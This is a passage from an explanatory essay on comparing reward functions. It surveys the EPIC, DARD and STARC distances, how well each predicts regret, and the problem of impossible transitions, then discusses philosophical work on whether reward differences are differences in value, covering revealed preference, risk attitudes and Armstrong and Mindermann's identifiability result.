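Rewards that differ only by scaling and a constant shift also agree under all dynamics if there are no terminal states. They can still lead to different choices when the agent has a fixed attitude to risk, such as exponential utility.

### How reward distances work

An equivalence gives only a yes or a no, and a learned reward almost never matches the intended one exactly. Several researchers have therefore defined distances between rewards. These are pseudometrics, so two different rewards can have a distance of zero. The usual method converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all rewards in some class, normalises the result to remove its scale, and measures the distance between the two results.

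Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, taken over actions and next states drawn from fixed distributions that have nothing to do with the dynamics. Let M be the average of m over all states. The standard form is

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

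Potential shaping doesn't change this. Raising the potential of a state lowers every reward for leaving it, which lowers m for that state by the same amount, and the two changes cancel. The M term cancels what remains. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

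The three-action pair has a single state, so the standard form is each reward minus its average, which is −2.7 for both. Reward A becomes 3.7, 3.6 and −7.3 for x, y and z, and reward B becomes 3.7, −7.3 and 3.6. Their correlation is −0.49, so their EPIC distance is 0.86. On this measure the two rewards are closer to opposite than to identical, although x is the best action under both.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced EPIC's averages over all pairs of states, many of which the agent could never visit in succession. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from the environment's dynamics:

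C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Here A is a random action, S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances whose standard form removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping. One way to compute it uses any fixed policy π, such as choosing at random. If V(s) is the expected return of π from s, the standard form is

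C(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s),

with the average taken over the true dynamics. This is what the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Under both the steady and the volatile reward, choosing at random is worth 1.5, so the standard form is 0.5 for the gamble and −0.5 for the safe action. The distance between the two rewards is zero.

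STARC allows many ways of normalising rewards and measuring the distance between them. Skalse and Abate use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For each reward, they choose the standard form with the smallest norm and divide it by that norm. They then take half the L2 distance between the two results, so the distance ranges from 0 to 1. For the three-action pair, this also gives 0.86. That example has only one possible next state, so there is nothing to redistribute.

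### How well the distances predict regret

Regret is the return, measured by the intended reward, that an agent loses by optimising a different one. Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 pseudometrics correlate with regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. With the L2 norm throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. STARC's standard form did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 comparisons where the other choices were the same.

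The correlations also depended on the choice of norm. The L1 norm, a sum of absolute values, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052. The test favoured STARC in one respect, because it measured regret in the same environment whose dynamics STARC had used, whereas EPIC is designed to use no information about the dynamics.

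Gleave and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to predict what happens when the environment changes. They prove that the regret of optimising reward B instead of reward A is at most

16K‖A‖D/(1 − γ)

under any dynamics, where D is the EPIC distance, ‖A‖ measures the size of the rewards, and K is larger when the coverage distribution gives too little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make. The guarantee is very general but loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 400. At γ = 0.9 the bound is then 64,000 times the size of the rewards times the distance.

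In practice EPIC predicted far more than this bound suggests. For example, two rewards on a small grid with a cliff have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent can slip, the optimal policy for one of them takes a longer route. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, so EPIC detects a difference that would not show in the behaviour of an optimal agent that never slips. Gleave and colleagues also learned rewards in a maze, then moved the wall and trained new agents on the learned rewards. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, computed from random movement in the original maze, and the trained agents' average return under the true reward.

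| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, state-only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, state-action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

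For the four learned rewards, a small distance accompanied a good return in both mazes. The researchers designed the last reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement seldom reaches that spot, so the distance measured on random movement is small. When they mixed in expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397. Any such distance can be misleading about transitions outside its coverage.

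### Scoring impossible transitions

EPIC needs a reward for every transition, including impossible ones. This may be harmless for a reward written by hand, but a learned reward isn't trained on impossible transitions. In an example from Wulfe and colleagues, a learned reward could assign almost any number to a home robot teleporting across a room.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests this problem with a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In an environment where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. Agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. EPIC also misranked learned rewards in a robot-arm task. It put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true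 reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182), but agents trained on the preference-based reward had an average return of 33, compared with 82 for the label-based one. DARD ranked the two correctly.

EPIC's use of impossible transitions is also why its results can apply to new dynamics, since a jump that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. Wulfe and colleagues accept this and recommend DARD where the dynamics are unlikely to change much. They also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

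DARD still uses some impossible transitions. Its last term pairs a state that follows s with a state that follows s', and the agent may be unable to go from one to the other. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition, so all policies are equally good under both, but their DARD distance is above zero because they differ on impossible transitions.

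Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Data can also be missing for transitions that are possible. In their simulations, rewards differed only by shaping, so the standard form of every transition should have been 0. EPIC's estimate was always right when the sample included all transitions. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

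Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, takes its averages over transitions that follow one another in the data. These averages alone would not remove all the shaping, so they add four more whose potentials cancel the rest. They used the distance to identify which agent's behaviour a reward had been inferred from, and it grouped rewards from the same agent more closely than earlier distances did.

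Nyanhongo and colleagues chose not to use STARC's standard form because estimating V takes the repeated computation that direct comparison was supposed to avoid. V can be estimated for a fixed random policy, so STARC requires no search for an optimal one, but the estimates can still be inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues tested a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2 on a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, where the true distance is 0, and 1.71 between the reward and its exact opposite, where the true distance is 2. The estimates put all four test rewards in the expected order, but the distances themselves were unreliable.

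### Why a tight distance has to ignore some differences

STARC's main advantage is theoretical. Take two policies such that R₂ ranks the second at least as high as the first. Switching from the first to the second looks harmless under R₂, but it may lose value under R₁. Let W be the largest such loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d satisfies

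L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d

for positive constants L and U that depend on the environment but not on the rewards. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and the lower bound means that a large distance always comes with a large possible loss.

Skalse and Abate state that any distance with both bounds is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the orders agree, no switch permitted under R₂ loses anything under R₁, so W is zero and the lower bound forces the distance to be zero. If the distance is zero, the upper bound rules out any loss, whichever reward is taken as R₁. No switch permitted under one reward is then a loss under the other, so the orders agree. (Rewards under which all policies tie need a separate condition.) Any two distances with both bounds also differ by at most a constant factor.

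EPIC has neither bound in this form. Suppose an agent's only choice is between a safe action and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. One reward function gives 1,002 or −998 for the gamble, another gives 1,000 or −1,000, and both give 1 for the safe action. The gamble averages 2 under the first and 0 under the second, so the two functions rank the actions in opposite order, and their STARC distance is 1. But they are almost perfectly correlated, so with uniform coverage their EPIC distance is below 0.002. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it allows a loss in proportion to the size of the rewards, and a loss of 1 is tiny next to 1,000. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with what the agent can gain or lose by its choices.

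Skalse and colleagues use the two-outcome pair from the bulbs example to prove that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. In a version with two states, two actions, uniform weights and γ = 0.9, the pair has an EPIC distance of 0.36, although the two rewards rank all policies alike under every dynamics. That distance is misleading as a predictor of regret, but it correctly indicates that the two rewards favour different outcomes.

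The table applies both distances to the examples. The STARC column uses the halved L2 version in each example's original environment.

| Pair of rewards | STARC | EPIC | What brings out the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions, A and B | 0.86 | 0.86 | Mistakes, or a ban on the best action |
| Two outcomes, red and white | 0 | 0.36 | A choice between the outcomes |
| Steady and volatile gamble | 0 | Above 0 | Risk aversion, or advance knowledge |
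| Plain and diagonal, slippery grid | 0 | Above 0 | Firm ground |
| Detour, original and shaped, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Another discount factor |
| A reward and ten times that reward | 0 | 0 | Exponential utility with a fixed coefficient |
| Two extensions to a new bridge, on the old transitions | 0 | 0 | The opening of the bridge |

The table gives no number for EPIC in some examples because the value depends on the coverage distribution and on the rewards for impossible transitions, which those examples don't specify. EPIC is zero for the detour only if the shaping term is also added to impossible transitions. If a designer changed only the three transitions the agent can make, EPIC would be above zero even at γ = 0.9, although every possible trajectory would have the same return under both versions.

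STARC depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so recomputing it for new conditions can change the distance between two rewards. The distance between the two grid rewards rises from 0 to 1 on firm ground, as does the distance between the two detour rewards at γ = 0.8. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act. In the bulb and gamble examples, the distance stays at 0 even with those dynamics as long as the agent has no more control over the outcome than before, because no policy separates the two rewards.

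### Measuring how far a value has moved

Suppose a developer infers an agent's reward before and after a round of training, and uses the distance between the two to measure how far the agent's values have moved. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, the STARC distance doesn't depend on which of the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour the learning method picks, but the EPIC distance can. A method could infer the steady reward from an unchanged agent on one occasion and the volatile reward on another, and the EPIC distance between them would suggest a change. STARC is therefore the safer choice when behaviour is the only evidence, but a STARC distance of zero can't show that the agent's attitude to the outcomes is the same as before.

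For the same reason, recomputing STARC under new dynamics is reliable only if the developer knows the rewards from some other source, such as the code that defines them or a person's comparisons of whole trajectories.

Normalisation also means that these distances measure changes in a reward's direction but not its size. If every reward shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the distance is zero, although a softmax agent with the same temperature would now choose almost at random. Reversing the sign of a very small reward gives a distance of 1, although it hardly changes a softmax agent's choices. A developer should therefore report the size of the reward alongside the distance.

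Every pseudometric satisfies the triangle inequality, which is useful for tracking gradual change. If each of ten rounds of training moves the reward by at most 0.02, the final reward is at most 0.2 from the original.

A distance must compare returns without averaging over chance to detect differences like the one between the steady and volatile rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested one such distance, episode return correlation, as a baseline for EPIC. It is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same sample of trajectories. If all the trajectories start in the same state, the distance is zero exactly when one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The two rewards are then trajectory-lottery equivalent on that sample. The steady and volatile rewards have a distance of 0.69 when the trajectories come from an agent that chooses at random.

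Gleave and colleagues preferred EPIC because this baseline can fail when the start state varies, since shaping then adds a different constant to the returns from each start state. In one of their tests, the baseline gave a distance of 0.56, rather than 0, between two equivalent rewards. Computing the correlation separately for each start state would fix this.

We can also compare the whole distribution of returns under each reward, one policy at a time. The policy that always gambles returns 2 for certain under the steady reward and either 14 or −10 under the volatile one. If we match the worst half of one distribution with the worst half of the other, and the best half with the best half, the average gap is 12. This comparison suits risk-averse agents, since expected utility and CVaR depend only on the distribution of returns. None of EPIC, DARD, STARC or the distance for sparse transitions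 compares return distributions.

Comparing return distributions can also miss a difference between rewards. If red and white flowers are equally likely and either one ends the task, every policy has the same distribution of returns under both rewards, because red and white swap places. Correlating returns trajectory by trajectory does separate the two rewards, with a distance of 0.43 for an agent that plants half the time. A distance between return distributions that removes scale also misses the change that makes an agent with exponential utility refuse a gamble, but one that keeps scale counts doubling every reward as a change even for an agent that would make all the same choices.

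## Which of these differences are differences in value

For almost any difference between two rewards, a developer can pick a distance that detects it or one that ignores it. The right choice depends on which differences are differences in what an agent cares about, and mathematics alone isn't enough to determine that. Economists and philosophers have argued about closely related questions for decades, mostly about people.

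### Rewards as tools

An engineer may regard a reward function as only a tool for producing behaviour. On this view, two rewards that produce the right behaviour are equally good, and there is no further question about which has the right content. The engineer asks which changes the robot might meet, such as a closed river or harder crossings, and ignores any difference between the rewards that wouldn't affect its behaviour under those changes.

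This is sensible engineering advice, but "the right behaviour" means the behaviour that somebody wants. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the agent's own goals from those of a designer, who gives the agent a reward as a signal. The tool view suits the designer's signal, since someone who wants parcels delivered can train a robot on a shaped reward without caring about rivers. But the view does not explain what the designer's own preferences consist of, although the signal exists to serve them.

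It also doesn't help someone who wants to find out what an agent wants. Skalse and Abate write mainly for this purpose, and they mention that scientists also use inverse reinforcement learning to understand animals. A biologist watching an animal treats its behaviour as evidence and wants to explain it, not reproduce it.

### Values as dispositions to choose

One could instead identify an agent's values with how it would choose in every possible situation. Two rewards would then express the same value if agents with those rewards would always choose the same way. This idea resembles the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. Economists use that theory to infer people's preferences from their choices, assuming that people choose rationally.

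Most of the earlier examples are differences in value because the agents would choose differently in some situation, even if that situation never occurs. Agents with rewards A and B would choose differently if action x were banned, and agents with the two grid rewards would choose differently on firm ground. The two gardeners would choose differently if offered a guaranteed red flower or a guaranteed white one.

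In the detour example, by contrast, an agent with γ = 0.9 makes the same choices under the original reward and the shaped one, however we rearrange the routes. Lowering γ replaces this agent with a less patient one that has different dispositions, rather than putting the same agent in a new situation. So on the dispositional view, the two rewards express the same value as long as each is paired with γ = 0.9. For the same reason, an agent with exponential utility keeps its values if we multiply its rewards by 10 and divide its coefficient of risk aversion by 10.

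The range of situations has to be wide. Abel and colleagues had earlier defined a goal as an ordering of policies in an environment. Bowling and colleagues object that this leaves little role for intelligence beyond carrying out the policy that defines the goal. They instead define goals as preferences over histories, without reference to any environment. On this definition, the steady and volatile rewards express different goals, although no policy in the original environment distinguishes them.

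Critics of revealed preference doubt that even a complete record of someone's choices would be enough to identify their preferences. The economist Amartya Sen noted that people's choices can depend on what else is on offer. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take an apple if there are two. No ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. A defender can treat taking the last apple as a separate outcome, but then someone has to judge the guest's motives to decide which features of the situation matter to the guest before inferring any preferences from the choices.

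The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo drinks poison because he believes that Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. An observer can misread a robot's choices in the same way. Suppose a robot with the delivery reward wrongly believes that only half of all crossings succeed. It values a crossing at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, so it takes the road. A robot that knew the true success rate of 80% would also value a crossing at 2.5 if losing the parcel earned −47.5 instead of −10. The two robots behave identically in this environment, even if they make softmax mistakes, although the first has a false belief and the second has a much larger penalty for losing the parcel.

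Someone who defines values by choices could count only the choices an agent would make if it knew the facts. Telling both robots the true success rate would distinguish them, because the misinformed robot would switch to the river. But an observer who uses this test has to know whether the robot believed what it heard, so the definition no longer rests on choices alone.

### Whether utility measures how good outcomes are

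The dispositional view also doesn't distinguish how much an agent wants something from how willing it is to gamble for it. Dyer and Sarin (1982), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, argue that standard measures of risk aversion mix these up. In their example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so economists would call this person risk-averse. But suppose going from no oranges to three matters to them as much as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, and the risk itself has no effect on the choice. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral.

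The same distinction may apply to the rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and of 10, 1 and 0. An observer who derives these numbers from two agents' choices between lotteries can't conclude that the agents disagree about how good the middle outcome is. Both may think it is exactly halfway between the best and the worst, while the first agent avoids risk and the second seeks it.

To find out, we would have to measure strength of preference without gambles. Dyer and Sarin review three methods:

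- Lottery questions measure strength of preference only if attitudes to risk play no separate role, which is the point at issue.
- Asking what people would pay to exchange one outcome for another works only if the value of the money doesn't depend on which outcome it accompanies.
- Asking people to compare differences directly relies on introspection, and no observed choice can confirm the answers.

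In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Sarin gives conditions under which lotteries measure strength of preference. The main one is that a person's comparison of differences in one state of the world doesn't depend on what they would get in the other states. Dyer and Sarin note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't guarantee this.

The same issue underlies a long dispute in ethics. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi considered rankings of lotteries by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall. He assumed that all these rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. From these assumptions, he proved that overall good is a sum of individual utilities on suitable scales. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the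 sum of people's well-being.

Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up utilities without showing that they measure well-being. Taking the square root of every utility, for instance, would keep all sure outcomes in the same order but change the gaps between them. Sen accepted that these utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever we talk about welfare. In Fleurbaey and Mongin's (2018) summary, Sen held that neither this theorem nor a companion result of Harsanyi's concerns utilitarianism proper.

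In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was any precise quantity that utility failed to measure. Everyone can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't decide between them. Greaves tentatively argues that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People agreed reasonably well about which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't fix an exact scale. On this view, Harsanyi made the word precise by choosing a scale. The philosopher John Broome similarly doubted whether we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another.

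In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but argues that their attempt to settle the matter with measurement theory doesn't meet the objection.

If Greaves is right, whether the middle outcome's 9 and 1 are different values partly depends on what we decide to mean by "how good". But sequences of rewards offer another way to set the scale. Greaves notes that if value is a sum over separate dimensions, the sum fixes a scale without any lotteries, though it is hard to find dimensions over which value plausibly adds up. In an MDP, the return is a sum over time steps, and Skalse and Abate's theorem on conceivable trajectories shows that a ranking of sure trajectories can determine it up to scale and a constant. So if someone's values add up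 over time, we can meaningfully ask whether they are averse to risk in their return. This condition is strong, and it fails for anyone who values variety, for whom a second day at the beach is worth less because of the first.

### A separate function for risk

Buchak (2014), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, treats attitudes toward risk as a separate element of rational choice. In her example, Alice and Bob both prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory explains both choices by a utility function that flattens as the amount rises, which fits Alice's reasons but not Bob's.

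In Buchak's theory, a gamble with two outcomes has the value

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a risk function. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of that improvement. A robot with the delivery reward and this risk function values going to the river and crossing at −9 + 0.64 × 22.5 = 5.4, so it takes the road for 6. It has the same reward as the robot that crosses. For Buchak, such agents want the same things and differ only in their strategy for getting them.

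Buchak's theory can also give the timid and bold agents the same utilities. The timid agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. The bold agent is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is only 10%. The middle outcome can have a utility of 5 for both if r(0.9) = 0.5 for the timid agent and r(0.1) = 0.5 for the bold one.

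Further choices can test this description. Suppose the timid agent faces an even chance of the middle outcome or the best. If it maximises expected utility and the middle outcome has a utility of 9, this gamble is as good as a 95% chance of the best outcome and a 5% chance of the worst. If instead the middle outcome has a utility of 5 and the risk function r is a power of p (about p^6.58), the gamble is only as good as a 90.1% chance of the best outcome and a 9.9% chance of the worst. The description with the risk function therefore predicts different choices.

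Real choices suggest that something like Buchak's rule is needed. In an example by Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to $0, $1 million and $5 million makes both preferences maximise expected utility. Buchak's rule accounts for both if r(p) = p² and the three amounts have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

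Buchak also cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone maximises expected utility and would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so an observer who attributes everyday caution entirely to the spacing of rewards can infer a reward that leads to absurd predictions about larger stakes.

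Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) agree that diminishing worth and dislike of risk are different. They borrow Bengt Hansson's example of a professional gambler who won't swap a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. The gambler is used to risk but has no use for a second copy. However, in *What is Risk Aversion?*, they deny that attitudes to risk are separate from desires. In their theory, an agent can care about chances as well as outcomes, and a cautious person is someone who wants a low chance of ending up with nothing. On this account, the cautious robot and the bold one differ in what they value, though not in how they value parcels.

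They also reject the reply that a utility function only has to represent choices, not the reasons behind them. We often want to explain why someone chose as they did. Advisers need utilities that exist before the choice they recommend. And a theory of how people reason has to separate considerations that people weigh separately.

Defenders of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes instead. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just ending up with nothing. According to the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), an agent who violates expected utility theory has preferences between acts that don't match her own estimates of their value, which is a reason to look for such a defence. Redescription moves the attitude to risk back into the reward, but the reward then depends on what might have happened.

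Whichever account is right, a separate attitude to risk can't explain every difference that shows up with a risk-averse agent. It can explain a difference only when the two rewards rank sure outcomes in the same order. The steady and volatile rewards don't, because only one ranks landing in the bad state above playing safe. The delivery reward and its redistributed version also rank sure outcomes differently, because the redistributed version gives 10 for a crossing even if the parcel is lost.

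Whether a difference in discounting is a difference in value depends on whether patience is part of value. If patience is separate, an agent with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.8 can have the same values and choose differently. Two agents with γ = 0.9 can also make all the same choices despite having different values, because one may have the original detour reward and the other the shaped one. If patience is part of value, a change in γ is a change in value. Bowling and colleagues are closer to this second position, since in their theory the agent's preferences over histories determine how it discounts.

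### Paying for steps and paying for the goal

Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which something has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because of what it leads to. Under the delivery reward, reaching the river has only instrumental value. The river-crossing reward turns the means into an end, and we can detect this by making crossings fail more often. The shaped delivery reward also gives a bonus for reaching the river, but it deducts the bonus later. At γ = 0.9, we can't tell from the robot's behavior in a task that runs its full course whether it has this reward or the original.

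Arguably, both rewards value the same thing, because a single reward has no meaning outside the return. A courier who receives part of the fee on setting out, and repays it with interest on arrival, doesn't come to value setting out as a result. Also, with or without shaping, a crossing that delivers the parcel earns 25 more than one that loses it. The river-crossing reward removes this difference.

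On the other hand, one could argue that the agents do differ in value, because they would act differently if they became less patient. At a lower discount factor, an agent with the shaped detour reward goes to the middle state to get the early reward, so it is hard to say that it values only the end of the route. The argument is strongest if rewards correspond to something real in the agent, such as pleasure. A person who is delighted by every promotion and later equally disappointed has a different inner life from someone who feels nothing either time, even if they make the same career choices.

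The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed to test for intrinsic value by asking whether a thing would be good if it existed alone. For the river, the answer depends on how we isolate it. If the robot goes there and stays forever, then under the shaped reward with potentials of 4 at the depot and 10 at the river, it earns 5 for the trip and −1 at every step afterward. Its discounted return is 5 − 9 = −4, less than the road's 2. If everything stops when the robot arrives, its return is 5, more than the road's 2. Under the original reward, the road's return is 6 and the river's is 0 in both cases.

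If we allow preferences about histories that break off, some preference at the original discount factor distinguishes the two rewards. Bowling and colleagues allow such preferences, and prove that when preferences over all lotteries between finite histories satisfy their axioms, those preferences determine the reward up to positive scaling. Shaping the reward therefore changes these preferences, such as whether it is better for everything to stop at the river or after a delivery by road. Preferences about where a history stops also distinguish an agent that earns its reward on arriving at the museum from one that earns it on leaving, because a history that ends inside the museum includes the reward only for the first agent.

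Whether shaping changes what an agent values therefore depends on whether the agent has preferences about unfinished histories. People plausibly do, since most can say whether they would be content if a journey ended halfway. For a robot whose tasks always run to the end, giving reward early may change when it is recorded without changing what the robot values.

### Dividing behaviour into values and planning

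All these positions except the dispositional one divide an agent into what it values and how it pursues those things. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine the division. The paper represents an agent as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

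If an observer assumes nothing about the planner, any reward fits any policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. The observer therefore learns nothing about the reward, even by knowing the policy perfectly. Whatever a helper then does on the agent's behalf, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

This looks like a problem that a preference for simple explanations could solve, since a planner made to order seems contrived. But some absurd explanations are very simple. Three of them fit the delivery robot:

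- The robot values nothing, and its planner always produces the policy we observe.
- The robot gets 1 for each action it actually takes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The robot gets −1 for each action it actually takes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A few extra lines of code can compute the policy from any pair that fits and then build each of these three explanations from that policy, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation. A reasonable account of a human, by contrast, must specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

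The claim that reasonable accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The argument also assumes a programming language that isn't designed to favour the reasonable account. But one result doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the policy stays the same and the program hardly gets longer. So describing a robot as wanting parcels lost and always choosing the worst plan for losing them is about as simple as describing it as wanting them delivered and planning well.

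Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, because the reversed pair can behave like the original in all of them. This problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity due to S'-redistribution, which observing behaviour under other dynamics can reduce. The ambiguity due to potential shaping also remains under every change of dynamics at a fixed discount factor, but shaping preserves the order of policies, whereas reversing the reward inverts it.

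An observer can therefore attribute an attitude toward risk or time either to the reward or to the planner, as the table shows.

| Behaviour | Explained by values | Explained by planning |
|---|---|---|
| A robot takes the road | Losing the parcel in a crossing earns less than −26.7 | The loss earns −10, but the robot gives bad outcomes extra weight |
| A robot goes to the river | Going there earns 4, and γ is 0.5 | Going there earns 0, and γ is 0.9 |
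| A customer joins a gym and doesn't exercise | They like being a member, and exercise isn't worth the effort to them | They want the benefits of exercise, but give the present too much weight |

Someone who identifies values with dispositions can reject this division, but then they can't describe the gym customer as failing to do what the customer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly object to revealed preference because missing an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to miss it.

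They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. Asking people what they want can also help, but the observer then has to assume something about how their answers relate to their values.

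Later work has tried to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they also found that a more accurate model reduces these errors. Knowing something about how an agent plans is therefore useful, even if that knowledge has to come from outside the behaviour the observer is trying to explain. For an artificial agent, it might come from the program, if the program stores a reward and searches for actions that maximise it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems do not rule this out, because they concern only what follows from the policy.

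One possible assumption is that planning habits are general, whereas values are specific. On this assumption, a robot that is cautious about parcels, fuel and time alike probably has a cautious planner, while one that is cautious only about parcels probably cares about parcels. Dyer and Sarin similarly conjectured that, after correcting for strength of preference, a person in a given role has the same attitude to risk whatever is at stake. In an early experiment, however, participants' attitudes to risk varied with what was at stake, even after this correction.
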